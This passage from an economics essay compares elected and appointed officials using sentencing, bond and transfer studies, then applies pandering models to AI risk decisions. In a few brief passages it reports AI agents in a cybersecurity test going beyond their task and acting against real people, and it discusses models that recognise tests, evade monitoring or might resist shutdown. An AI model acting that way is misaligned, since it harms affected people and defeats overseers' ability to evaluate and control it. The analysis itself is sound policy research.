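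Lower prices are also not necessarily better policy. Suppose a power station costs $100 million to build, lasts twenty years and costs $3 million a year to run. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the company needs to earn about $11 million a year to make building it worthwhile. Once the station exists, the company will keep running it for anything above $3 million. A regulator who allows only $6 million saves consumers $5 million a year and the station keeps running, but later nobody wants to build a new one.

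This is the same problem of broken promises, with investors in place of workers who expect low inflation. A low price could mean either that an elected regulator has stopped a monopoly from overcharging or that she is using up past investment to please today's voters. Besley and Coate's finding that elected regulators are more pro-consumer shows whose side they take, but a test of whether they do harm would have to follow investment and reliability for decades.

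Guerriero's model predicts that states will elect their supervisors where the risk of expropriating past investment is lower. If so, low prices do the least damage in the states that hold elections, and the experience of those states is a poor guide for a state that needs many new power stations.

### Judges and discrimination claims

*Judicial Accountability and Economic Policy Outcomes* (Besley and Payne, 2003) makes the same kind of comparison for courts. In 37 of the 48 continental states, citizens have a direct say in choosing or reappointing judges. Between 1973 and 2000, workers filed fewer employment discrimination charges in states that appointed their judges. The published version, *Implementation of Anti-Discrimination Policy* (2013), confirms that the difference was significant.

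Besley and Payne found that the result appeared to come from judges facing re-election rather than from a difference in the kind of person who became a judge. One plausible explanation is that employees outnumber employers among voters, so workers expect a better hearing from a judge who needs votes.

It is hard to say whether that is good for the public. Fewer charges could mean that workers with good cases gave up, that fewer people brought weak cases, or that employers in those states discriminated less. The number of charges is also only an indirect measure of what judges decide. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, cite Besley and Payne's work as an example of the weakness of comparing states. The way a state retains its judges may be correlated with something else that affects the outcome.

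### Sentences as an election approaches

It is better to compare the same judge's decisions early and late in her term. The person and the court stay the same, but she has more reason to think about voters as the election approaches. Suppose keeping office is worth 1.35 times as much to her as making the decision she prefers, if the vote is tomorrow. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, keeping office is worth only 0.83 times as much if the vote is ten years away. In Maskin and Tirole's terms, she has a weak office motive for the first four years of a ten-year term and a strong one for the last six.

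Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, looked for such a change in 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery that Pennsylvania judges passed in the 1990s. These judges serve ten-year terms and then face a yes-or-no vote with no opponent, which should be among the weakest forms of electoral pressure. Sentences still got longer as the vote approached. Huber and Gordon estimate that the increase over a full term was between 2.9 and 4.3 months, or 24 to 37 per cent of the median sentence of about a year. Across all the cases, they attribute between 1,818 and 2,705 years of prison time to elections, and the larger figure is 5.9 per cent of the total.

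The analysis accounted for the sentencing guidelines, the defendant's record and age, the type of conviction and, in one version, every fixed characteristic of each judge. Prosecutors also face elections, but they serve four-year terms, and judges in the same district come up for a vote in different years, so a prosecutor's campaign would coincide with the start of one judge's term and the end of another's.

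Judges would become harsher rather than more lenient because voters know almost nothing about most trials and react to the one case that makes the news. Huber and Gordon compare this to a fire alarm. Victims' groups, police unions and reporters can point to a man who left prison early and robbed someone else. Excessive punishment is harder to publicize because nearly every convict complains of it, and wrongful punishments are discovered years later.

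In the pandering model's terms, voters get almost no feedback that could lead them to reward a judge for resisting public opinion, because the news rarely covers prisoners who serve two years too many or who leave early and stay out of trouble.

Huber and Gordon found that the effect was large in liberal districts but could not be distinguished from zero in moderate and conservative ones, where judges were presumably harsh enough already. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that judges are more lenient than the public and move towards its views when they need votes, which predicts the largest effect in the most conservative districts. Judges also did not become more lenient to satisfy lenient voters. Even the judge who ranked as most punitive on their measure added about two and a half months to sentences over a term.

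Berdejó and Yuchtman found a similar pattern in Washington State, where judges run every four years in elections open to challengers. They studied 18,447 cases of assault, murder, rape and robbery sentenced between 1995 and 2006. Sentences at the end of a judge's electoral cycle were 6.8 months longer than at the beginning, about 10 per cent of the average sentence.

Berdejó and Yuchtman's checks are the most thorough in this literature. They found no cycle among judges who were about to retire and so faced no election, and none for minor crimes, which newspapers seldom cover. Sentences in neighbouring Oregon, which elects judges on a different calendar, did not follow the Washington pattern. The mix of cases was similar just before and just after elections, although plea agreements were slightly less common before them (87.7 per cent against 89.2 per cent). Berdejó and Yuchtman also tested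 whether the frequency of each of 115 categories in the guidelines changed in the last six months of a cycle. Five showed a change, about as many as chance would produce.

Few of these judges were at real risk of losing re-election. In 456 attempts, they faced a primary opponent 39 times and a general-election opponent only four times. Elections may still have influenced their decisions, since judges who give potential opponents nothing to campaign on may never be challenged.

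Sentences above the range that the state's guidelines recommend became 50 per cent more common over the cycle and accounted for much of the increase. This suggests that a legislature could remove part of the effect, without changing elections, by narrowing judges' freedom to exceed the range.

### How general the sentencing cycle is

Until recently, the evidence on sentencing cycles came from four states. Dippel and Poyker (2021, *Rules Versus Norms*) collected more than three million sentencing decisions from ten states, nine of which elect judges in some way. They again found cycles for serious crimes in Washington (4.3 months), North Carolina (3.0 months) and Pennsylvania (15.2 months). None of the other six states with elections had a statistically significant cycle. In Virginia, where the legislature appoints and reappoints judges, the estimate was negative and also statistically insignificant.

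This weakens the common view that elections make American judges harsher everywhere, but it does not show that the six states have no cycle. The estimate was positive in all but one of them, and some estimates were very imprecise. Alabama's was 4.4 months, slightly above Washington's, though the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 22 months to a rise of about 30. Dippel and Poyker found a cycle in three states, but only North Carolina's is significant under both of their methods for calculating uncertainty. Washington's and Pennsylvania's are each significant under only one.

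| Study | Place | Increase in sentence over a judge's cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Huber and Gordon | Pennsylvania, 1990s | 2.9 to 4.3 months |
| Berdejó and Yuchtman | Washington, 1995–2006 | 6.8 months |
| Dippel and Poyker | Washington, 2004–2015 | 4.3 months |
| Dippel and Poyker | North Carolina, 2006–2016 | 3.0 months |
| Dippel and Poyker | Pennsylvania, 2001–2016 | 15.2 months |
| Dippel and Poyker | Six other states with elections | Not statistically significant |

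The two Pennsylvania figures are not directly comparable because the average sentence in Dippel and Poyker's data is nearly three times as long as in Huber and Gordon's.

Dippel and Poyker think the differences between states depend less on formal election rules than on whether people think it acceptable to run against a sitting judge. In their pooled data, whether incumbents face challengers was by far the best predictor of a cycle. But Kentucky and Tennessee have no clear cycle, although challengers appear in 33 and 37 per cent of their races, compared with 32 per cent in Washington, which does have one. Pennsylvania also has a clear cycle, although its sitting judges face no opponents when they seek another ten years.

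### Elected and appointed judges in one state

Sentencing cycles show how an elected judge's sentences change as an election approaches, but not how an appointed judge would have decided. Kansas allows a more direct comparison, because the governor appoints trial judges in some districts and voters elect them in others, and all of them apply the same state criminal law. *Preferences and Incentives of Appointed and Elected Public Officials* (Lim 2013) uses their sentences to estimate what each group of judges wanted and how much they cared about keeping their jobs.

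Appointment and election can both bring judges' sentences close to what voters want. The governor does this by picking judges with similar preferences. Elections are poor at selecting judges by their preferences, but they give judges strong reasons to please voters once in office. Harshness varied with the politics of the district only among elected judges.

Elected and appointed judges in Kansas apparently come from different pools, whereas Maskin and Tirole's model assumes, for convenience, that politicians and appointees come from the same one. Lim also found that elections worked well only if the job was worth keeping, much as Barro's formula predicts, so a state that elects badly paid judges may neither select good judges nor discipline them well.

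The design is limited because districts within Kansas still differ from one another, and because Lim's estimates depend on a mathematical model of how judges weigh sentences against re-election. The appointed judges are also not strictly unaccountable, since they face a yes-or-no vote at the end of each term, according to an early version of the study, *Turnover and Accountability of Appointed and Elected Judges* (2008). Berdejó and Yuchtman note that Gordon and Huber, in later work on Kansas, found sentencing cycles where judges ran in partisan elections and none where they faced only this kind of vote. A weak threat of removal was enough to change sentences in Pennsylvania, but apparently not in Kansas.

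Voters sometimes remove judges who resist their preferences. *Electoral Connection in Court* found that judges from moderately conservative districts passed harsher sentences, while judges from increasingly conservative districts did not change their sentencing and won re-election less often. However, voters may respond to things that have little to do with a judge's work. *Elections and the Quality of Public Officials* (Lim and Snyder, 2012) studied judicial elections in 39 states from 1990 to 2010 and found that people voted very largely by party where ballots showed the candidates' parties.

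### Borrowing by cities

City treasurers manage debt, so their work comes closest to the task that Alesina and Tabellini had in mind. It is also unusually easy to judge, because nearly all residents want their city to borrow cheaply, whereas they may disagree about prison sentences.

Whalley (2013), in *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers*, found that Californian cities with appointed treasurers paid 19 to 31 per cent less to borrow. The first version, *Elected Versus Appointed Policymakers*, put the saving at 13 to 23 per cent and calculated that cities with elected treasurers could together save more than $20 million a year by appointing them instead.

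Appointed treasurers might simply be more common in well-run cities that lenders already trust. To address this, Whalley used the referendums in which Californian cities often decide whether to appoint or elect their treasurer. A city where 51 per cent voted to appoint is probably much like one where 49 per cent did, but only the first gets an appointed treasurer. In the August 2010 draft, Whalley found that appointed treasurers reduced borrowing costs by 20 to 29 per cent when he compared cities with close votes, and by 17 to 31 per cent when he compared all cities and adjusted for their finances and population. The similar estimates suggest that hidden differences between cities did not distort the simpler comparison much, though the referendum estimate strictly applies only to cities where opinion was closely divided.

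Most of the saving came from refinancing old debt when interest rates fell, which requires someone to watch the market and recognise a good time to refinance. In a typical year, a city that sold a short-term note in the most expensive tenth of weeks would pay 22 per cent more interest than one that sold in the cheapest tenth. Whalley found little sign that appointed treasurers saved money when issuing new debt, where they could have cut payments to politically connected banks. He concluded that the treasurers' skill and effort mattered more than pressure from interest groups.

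Whalley could not separate skill from effort, which matters because Alesina and Tabellini's case for officials rests on effort. Elected treasurers in California need only live in the city and, usually, have no criminal conviction. A city can appoint someone from anywhere, often with a graduate degree in business or public policy. Appointees may therefore do better because cities hire people who know about debt, in which case an exam for candidates might achieve much the same. He asked cities for their treasurers' qualifications, but too few had kept records.

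Electoral pressure can sometimes improve borrowing decisions. Moszoro and Spiller (2018), in *Political Hazards and the Choice of Contracting*, found that mayors who were likely to lose office chose competitive bidding for bond sales more often, instead of negotiating with one bank. The effect was stronger for elected mayors than for appointed city managers, and it grew as elections approached. Whalley describes competitive sales as the cheaper method. An opponent can easily accuse a mayor of doing a favour for a bank, but it is much harder to explain that the treasurer missed a chance to refinance. So elections seem to improve the parts of the job that are easy to attack, but not the rest.

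### Money for Indian states

The evidence behind Alesina and Tabellini's remark that officials redistribute well comes from India. The Finance Commission, an independent agency with constitutional authority, allocated some of the central government's money to the states, while the national political leadership controlled the grants for development plans. Stuti Khemani of the World Bank compared the two kinds of funding for 15 states between 1972 and 1995.

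The politicians' grants favoured states that the national ruling party also governed, especially where the party held fewer of the state's seats and so had more to win. The Finance Commission's transfers gave more to states under other parties. The comparison is strong because the same states received both kinds of money in the same years, so differences between states cannot explain the contrast. The result fits the model in which a politician distributes money to win votes and an official doesn't.

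The difference still doesn't prove that the independent commission divided the money fairly. Its members may have been correcting for the politicians' grants, in which case the favoured states would have gained less from their connections than the grants alone suggest. Some of the difference may also reflect the two bodies' different jobs.

### Does responding to opinion harm voters?

In 2004 Canes-Wrone and Shotts compared American presidents' budget proposals with polls on whether the public wanted more or less spending on each subject. Presidents followed opinion more closely on subjects that people knew from everyday life. They were also more responsive when an election was near or their approval ratings were middling, as the theory of close races predicts.

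The finding about familiar subjects is reassuring if it holds generally, because people are more likely to be right about what they know at first hand. But a poll and a budget do not reveal whether a president who proposes what the public wants privately agrees or is pandering against better information. The case of Earl Warren and the loyalty oath is unusual because Warren later wrote down what he had thought.

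The sentencing studies also do not show whether judges are too harsh before an election or too lenient early in the term, and Huber and Gordon say that their results fit either. A large majority of Americans would probably say too lenient. In surveys from 1972 to 2006, about 83 per cent said that their local courts were not harsh enough.

People's general opinions about courts may differ from what they would want if they sat through a trial. Huber and Gordon describe an experiment by Roberts and Edwards in which some people read a newspaper report of a sentence and others read a fuller account of the court proceedings. Almost all of those who read the newspaper report wanted a harsher sentence, while far fewer of those who read the fuller account thought the sentence too lenient. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that pandering does harm, since a judge who sentences to satisfy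 newspaper readers gives voters what they would reject if they had more information. Applying this result to the Pennsylvania cases is an inference, though, because nobody asked voters to read those case files.

Inconsistent sentencing is harmful whatever the right sentence is. Two people who commit the same robbery should not serve terms that differ by several months because one judge faces a vote this year and the other does not. Huber and Gordon regard this as a drawback of electing judges, but they doubt that appointment alone would fix it. A judge who needs a governor or a commission to reappoint her might change her sentences to please them instead. Removing the cycle of elections or reappointments would take a single long term or life tenure, a more drastic change than replacing elections with appointments.

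Elections may also harm people who are a minority at the polls. *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals* (Harvey and Yntiso 2021) reports a 2017 study by Park in which judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences only as partisan elections approached. That would resemble Maskin and Tirole's case of a majority hurting a minority. But earlier work on North Carolina found a stronger electoral cycle in sentencing for white defendants, and Dippel and Poyker found no significant difference by race in any state they could test. Harvey and Yntiso urge researchers to study more closely who becomes a judge under each system, and how the effects differ with the race of both judge and defendant.

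Losing the right to elect officials might itself be a harm. *Elections Improve Support for State Trial Court Judges in the United States* (Stone and Olson, 2024) reports a national survey experiment in which people preferred elected trial judges to appointed ones, but the method of selection made no difference to how legitimate they thought the courts were.

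## Voter knowledge and slow feedback in decisions about AI risk

Researchers can compare elected judges and treasurers with appointed ones because American states and cities have had both for decades. Decisions about AI risk, such as whether a company may release a powerful new system, have no comparable record, so researchers can only ask whether these decisions meet the conditions in Maskin and Tirole's pandering model. Their 2004 paper doesn't discuss AI, and any implications for AI are inferences from those conditions. Apart from the poll results, the numbers below are illustrative.

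### What the public wants

Most Americans want more caution about AI. In February 2026, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September the figures were 64 and 8 per cent, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Also that month, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47 per cent thought companies should slow down, and another 30 per cent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

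In Maskin and Tirole's terms, the popular action on AI is usually the cautious one, so a politician who panders will tend to be too strict. She might block a system she knows to be safe, and patients would wait longer for the drugs it could have helped discover.

Which action is popular also depends on the options voters are comparing. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. They preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban by 66 to 21. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative included rules. The respondents were online volunteers, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but shifts that large are hard to dismiss. Whoever chooses the alternatives therefore has considerable influence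 over what a pandering politician will do.

### What the public knows

The chance that the popular action is right, p, depends more on whether the question is technical or a familiar one about values than on how many people favour the action. So the finding that 64 per cent of people think AI is moving too fast does not mean that p is 0.64.

How much risk to accept in return for faster progress is largely a question of values. Voters' answers remain broadly the same when pollsters change the wording. When the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but one would expect them from voters who know what they want.

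Whether a particular system can deceive the people testing it is a technical question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that just under half of American adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans, and even fewer could assess its ability to prevent people from shutting it down. The institute decided which answers counted as accurate, so this is only rough evidence. When asked about their own knowledge in a March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 45 per cent said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47 per cent a year before.

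Deciding whether to release one system involves both kinds of question. Voters might be right that nobody should release a system with more than a one in a thousand chance of causing mass deaths, but not know whether a particular system exceeds that limit. p might plausibly be 0.75 for the question of how much risk to accept and 0.55 for the question of whether the system exceeds it.

Public opinion on AI is less settled than the totals suggest. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry has risen from 42 to 61 per cent since 2023, while the share of conservatives has stayed at about 45 per cent. Polls disagree about how concern varies with age. The AI Policy Institute found that concern about AI rises steeply with age, but *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and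 Sanders, 2026) reports more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. Where voters differ, Maskin and Tirole let p describe the median voter, and their results hold only if the policy that is best for the median voter is also best overall. This condition is more doubtful if some groups would lose their jobs and others would gain.

### Disasters that do not happen

Voters can quickly judge some government decisions about AI. Suppose a government lets a chatbot decide claims for housing benefit, and the chatbot wrongly refuses thousands of people. They will complain within weeks, and voters will know about the mistake well before the next election. Feedback that fast can give even a minister with bad goals a reason to decide well, which is an argument for leaving such decisions to politicians rather than unaccountable officials.

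Feedback on catastrophic risk is much slower. Suppose voters think a new system is 70 per cent likely to be dangerous, and a dangerous system has a one in five chance of causing an obvious disaster within two years. If the government allows its release and two quiet years follow, voters should still think it 65 per cent likely to be dangerous. If the government blocks it, they learn nothing, because a disaster it prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen. Central bankers have this problem with financial crises, but they can estimate how often crises occur from past ones.

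The effect of slow feedback depends on which way public opinion leans. If caution is popular, a minister with a strong office motive will block a system she knows to be safe, since voters are unlikely to find out that she was wrong. If release is popular, perhaps because people already rely on an earlier version, the danger is greater. A minister who releases a new version she knows to be dangerous has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the election before anything goes wrong. With a delta of 2, releasing it is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to her, while blocking it is worth only 1 because voters will never see that she was right.

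Voters may also learn of a mistake too late, through a catastrophe. In Maskin and Tirole's model, voters use what they learn from the first decision to choose who makes the second, and the two decisions matter equally. After an irreversible disaster, there may be little left to decide, and losing office would add little to the minister's losses. But a minister who was certain that a system would kill everyone, herself included, would have no reason to release it, whatever the voters wanted. The harder cases involve ministers who underestimate the risk or would accept a higher risk than the public would.

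### Learning by using the technology

Releasing the technology is one way to get feedback sooner. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that it is the only way to learn about most effects on society. If laboratories could reveal the harms first, regulators could wait for the results. He cites work by Joshua Gans on when it is worth letting an industry grow faster to learn sooner.

Callander adds that an industry gains political power as it grows, because it acquires employees who vote, money for campaigns and a public that likes its products. By the time a regulator knows which rules are needed, the industry may be able to stop her from imposing them. His cautionary example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest contributor to campaigns in the 2024 American elections.

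If in any month the harm is twice as likely to come to light as the industry is to become strong enough to block new rules, the harm will come to light first about two times in three. Releasing systems faster speeds up both processes and leaves these odds unchanged. The odds improve only if something separately slows the industry's political growth. If its monthly chance of becoming strong enough were halved, the harm would come to light first four times in five. Maskin and Tirole's model leaves out this problem because whoever holds office in the second period can choose either action.

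Callander may understate how much people can learn before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as now emerging earlier, during development. In August, the institute reported that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people, one of several incidents in the sector. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing about the start of October, after tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring.

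Near misses like this are valuable because they reveal a danger while doing only a small fraction of the harm it could do. But they mostly show what a type of system can do and rarely show whether a minister's last decision was right, so they raise p for future decisions more than they raise q for past ones.

Tests are also less informative if a system can tell it is being tested. Suppose one system in five is dangerous, and a test catches 80 per cent of dangerous systems and never fails a safe one. A system that passes is then about 5 per cent likely to be dangerous. If most dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well during it, so that the test catches only 20 per cent of them, a system that passes is still about 17 per cent likely to be dangerous. In September, Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate systems that don't believe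 anyone is watching (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. This affects appointed officials as much as voters, since the officials would rely on the same tests.

### How good the experts would have to be

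The earlier formula for officials who can be wrong, where s is the chance that an official is congruent and r the chance that her judgement is right, can also take this form:

1/2 + (2s − 1)(2r − 1)/2

The two quantities count equally, and if either is one half, the official does no better than a coin toss. The table gives the accuracy she needs to match the public on a single decision.

| Chance that the official is congruent (s) | Technical question, p = 0.55 | Intermediate question, p = 0.60 | Question of values, p = 0.75 |
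|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.75 | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The requirement looks modest on technical questions, but specialists may disagree too much to meet it. If they split 60 to 40 on whether a system is dangerous, a specialist picked at random is right at most 60 per cent of the time. With s at 0.8, she would make the right decision at most 56 per cent of the time, barely better than the voters' 55 per cent. A committee that followed the majority of specialists would do better if that majority was usually right.

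In September 2026 prominent people in the industry disagreed mostly about the remedy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that companies must improve their systems more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed but said he did not mean stopping. Selsam thought that just being more careful would not limit the long-term risk enough. The investor David Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they were worried, and suspected that their call for rules was a bid for "regulatory capture". An expert official might help with the factual part of this dispute, but would have much less of an advantage in deciding how much to give up for safety and whom to trust.

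The people who know most about advanced systems tend to work, or to have worked, for the companies that build them. Suppose an engineer from one of these companies judges correctly 85 per cent of the time but is only 65 per cent likely to share the public's goals, and an academic judges correctly 70 per cent of the time but is 85 per cent likely to share them. The engineer makes the right decision 60.5 per cent of the time and the academic 64 per cent. The engineer would be the better choice if her chance of sharing the public's goals were above 70 per cent. Hopes of an industry job after leaving office could lower that chance for either of them.

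Refusing to hire from the industry does not solve the problem, because officials would still depend on companies for information. Callander cites his work with Hongyi Li, in which companies know more than the regulator about possible harms. The regulator finds it hard to get companies to reveal what they know when they hope to profit, and competition between them makes this harder. Callander also points out that the legislature can decide in advance whether lawyers, economists or people with technical training should run the agency. In the terms used here, the legislature would be choosing a combination of s and r.

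Capture can lead to strict rules as well as lax ones. Callander notes that companies that enter a market early may lobby for standards that suit their own technology and keep competitors out. An official who wanted to help them would favour strict rules, which are popular, and voters who re-elect whoever chooses the popular action would keep her in office. Elections are therefore a poor defence against this kind of capture. The public seems aware of the problem but unsure what to make of it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet in another poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60 per cent thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

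### Politicians before the 2026 midterms

In mid-September, with an election approaching, President Trump called the risks of AI a "hoax" and said he was a sufficient guardrail against it, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Some Republicans in tight races took a different position. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Susan Collins wanted to balance AI's promise with its risks, and that Senate candidate Mike Rogers said the country must slow AI down. Texas Governor Greg Abbott reversed his position on new data centres and urged regulators to stop issuing permits, according to Leubsdorf's *Trump's adamant AI stance* (2026). Among Democrats, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

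The pattern fits the theory that politicians in close races follow public opinion, but it doesn't prove that anyone pandered, because outsiders can't see what these politicians privately believe. The heads of the largest AI companies had also just asked for a slowdown, and that new information could change an honest person's mind. Trump cannot run for president again, so the model predicts that he would follow his own convictions, but it doesn't predict whether those convictions are good for the public. A fair test would cover every candidate, including those in safe seats and those who are retiring, and would check whether the cautious ones stayed cautious after November. The sentencing studies made similar comparisons among judges.

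AI may also matter too little to voters for politicians to pander on it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Hashim and colleagues found that AI ranked 22nd among voters' concerns.

Maskin and Tirole's basic model has a single issue, so a minister who takes the unpopular side loses her job. When re-election is only partly at stake, she panders if

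delta × (increase in her chance of re-election from the popular action) > 1

If backing strict rules raises a politician's chance of winning by ten percentage points, she will back them against her convictions only if delta is above 10. By that measure, few politicians would let public opinion decide how they vote on AI policy.

Delta is probably much higher for speeches than for policy decisions, because it rises as the value of following one's convictions falls, and a senator probably values saying what she thinks much less than deciding a policy. If an ordinary policy decision is worth 100 to her, another term is worth 135, and speaking her mind is worth 5, then delta is 1.35 for the policy decision and 27 for the speech. A ten-point gain in her chance of reelection is then more than enough to change what she says. We should therefore expect statements to follow the polls before policies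 do, and September's statements are weak evidence about how the same people will vote on a bill.

But low public interest doesn't leave politicians free to do what is right. Callander argues that politicians can ignore people's views on an issue that doesn't affect how those people vote, and that they listen to groups that can deliver votes, money or a persuasive message. A politician may then please the industry even when polls show that a large majority favours caution. Pandering to voters becomes a bigger worry if AI becomes an issue that decides elections, as it may already be in places where people are arguing about a data centre.

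### A decision both technical and important

Maskin and Tirole would give technical decisions with slow feedback to unaccountable officials, and the most important decisions to politicians. Some decisions about AI risk fit both descriptions, and they don't say who should make those.

Suppose the first of the two decisions counts k times as much as the second. If a politician panders on it, the public does k(s − p) points worse than with an unaccountable official. The gain from being able to replace a politician who doesn't pander does not depend on k. The comparison for p = 0.6 and s = 0.8 is as follows.

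| Weight of the first decision (k) | Loss if the politician panders | Gain if she does not | Highest chance of pandering at which voters should still prefer her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.032 | 14% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.032 | 3% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.032 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 10.0 | 0.032 | 0.3% |

So a decision's importance to the public is, by itself, a reason to give it to the unaccountable official. It favours the politician only if she also has a large personal stake in getting the decision right. If another term is worth 135 to her and her job depends entirely on this decision, she stops pandering once getting it right is worth more than 135 to her, which is only about a third more than for an ordinary decision.

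The size of this personal stake matters even more if finding the right answer takes work. Suppose investigating reduces an official's payoff by 20, and p is still 0.6. A congruent unaccountable official will investigate if the decision is worth at least 50 to her. For a congruent politician, the decision must be worth at least 50 plus 135 times the increase in her chance of re-election from taking the popular action.

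| Value of the decision to a congruent official (ordinary decision = 100) | Unaccountable official | Politician who gains ten points from the popular action | Politician whose job depends entirely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Does not investigate | Does not investigate | Does not investigate |
| 60 | Investigates | Does not investigate | Does not investigate |
| 100 | Investigates | Investigates | Does not investigate |
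| 200 | Investigates | Investigates | Investigates |

In the first row, the unaccountable official doesn't help either. If officials with bad goals don't investigate, they choose the option that voters think less likely to be right. The unaccountable official is then right 56 per cent of the time on average, compared with 60 per cent for a referendum. In the third row, the case for the unaccountable official depends on how much the decision affects elections. As long as voters rank AI 22nd, a politician might do the work just as well.

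Whether importance protects against pandering therefore depends on what officials care about. If they want to be remembered for a success, preventing a disaster is worth little to them because nobody will know they prevented it, so their stake stays small however large k becomes. If they care about the outcome itself, as the committed civil servants in Gailmard and Patty's model do, their stake grows with the danger, so importance does protect against pandering. Real officials presumably want both, in proportions nobody has measured for AI.

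The sentencing cycle in Washington State gives some reason to doubt Maskin and Tirole's view that importance protects against pandering, because it appeared only for serious crimes. Those cases surely mattered more to the judges, but they also got into the newspapers, and fear of bad publicity seems to have been the stronger influence. Officials may likewise pander more on AI as the public takes more interest in it. A similar study of AI would need many politicians deciding the same question, some in close races and others in safe seats or about to retire. If those in close races moved towards public opinion on minor AI questions but not on major ones, that would support Maskin and Tirole's view. It would also help to know which politicians had asked for technical evidence before deciding.

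Even then, society could act on the answer only if it could recognise the important decisions beforehand. Maskin and Tirole note that a constitution can treat a class of decisions differently only if it can describe some feature of them in advance, such as whether they concern going to war. Important decisions about AI are harder to describe in advance. The AI Security Institute's agents were able to act against real people because the institute had given them internet access to make a test more realistic, and few constitutions would have classed that as a major decision.

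## Which AI risk decisions the models would delegate

In Alesina and Tabellini's model, voters assign tasks one at a time, so they can let an official manage the national debt and leave foreign policy to politicians. AI risk policy also consists of several tasks. Deciding how much danger a country should accept in return for faster medical research has little in common with checking whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, so one kind of decision-maker is unlikely to suit both.

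The table applies the models' conditions to five decisions about AI risk. Neither pair of economists wrote about AI, so the entries are judgements, and another reader might fill in some cells differently.

| Condition | How much catastrophic risk to accept | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Approving or stopping a release | Emergency response | Sharing gains and job losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
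| Ability uncertainty | Low | High | High | High | Low |
| Stability of goals | Moderate | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Writable mandate | No, since this decision sets the mandate | Mostly | For some dangers | Only for a short pause | Only as a formula |
| Vested interests | Strong | Moderate | Very strong, and rivals compete | Strong | Strong |
| Redistribution | Some | Little | Between companies | Some | Nearly all of it |
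| Minority harm | People abroad and future generations | Little | Possible | Users who lose access | Workers in a few occupations |
| Predicted decision-maker | Politicians | Career-minded official who publishes results | Mixed | Official for some days, then politicians | Politicians, with officials applying formulas |

### Goals, tests and emergencies

Politicians should decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. Nobody is an expert on how much risk other people should take, so decision-makers hardly differ in ability on this question, and voters know more about it than about the technical ones. The politicians' decision also gives officials their mandate. If a legislature rules out any system with more than a one in 10,000 chance a year of causing mass deaths, a testing body knows what to test for. If the legislature asks for safety and innovation without saying how to trade them off,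 the official has two missions and will favour the one that impresses her future employers.

Many of the people at risk from AI have no vote, because they live abroad or are not yet born. In Maskin and Tirole's model, a politician builds a dam when he can win without the votes of the people upstream, and an appointee would protect them only if she happened to care about them. A fixed ceiling on risk, like a flat ban on dams, would not depend on anyone's motives, though someone would still have to set the ceiling.

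Testing suits a career-minded official if some testers are visibly better than others. Suppose a tester reports that a model cannot find a certain kind of software flaw. An outside researcher can prove the tester wrong within weeks by using the model to find one, so the tester has good reason to be careful. If the tester reports that the model would never resist being shut down, nobody may be able to check for years. Maskin and Tirole's official, who works from conviction, is the better choice for that kind of danger.

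Emergencies leave no time for a legislature to debate, and nobody can list them in advance. Suppose an AI model seems to be attacking other companies' computers. A real attack does 50 units of damage a day, a needless shutdown does 1, and politicians need ten days to find out what happened. An immediate shutdown is worthwhile if more than about 2 per cent of alarms are real. If one alarm in ten is real, a ten-day shutdown prevents 50 units of damage on average and causes 9. Officials may raise alarms too readily, as in Gratton and Lee's model, because their jobs are safe. So the power to pause an AI model should lapse after ten days unless politicians renew it. Politicians are better placed to decide on a longer pause, since that depends on what the public wants in circumstances no mandate covered.

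Deciding how to share AI's gains and job losses is mostly redistribution. Alesina and Tabellini's results favor an official if a law can define a fair division, and a politician if the losers need compensation that no law can specify in advance. AI's effects on jobs look more like the second case. Whether the politician would compensate the losers depends on whether he needs their votes. Office workers are a large part of any majority, but translators are a small group and may do better under a formula that an official applies to everyone who loses a job.

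### Why release decisions are mixed

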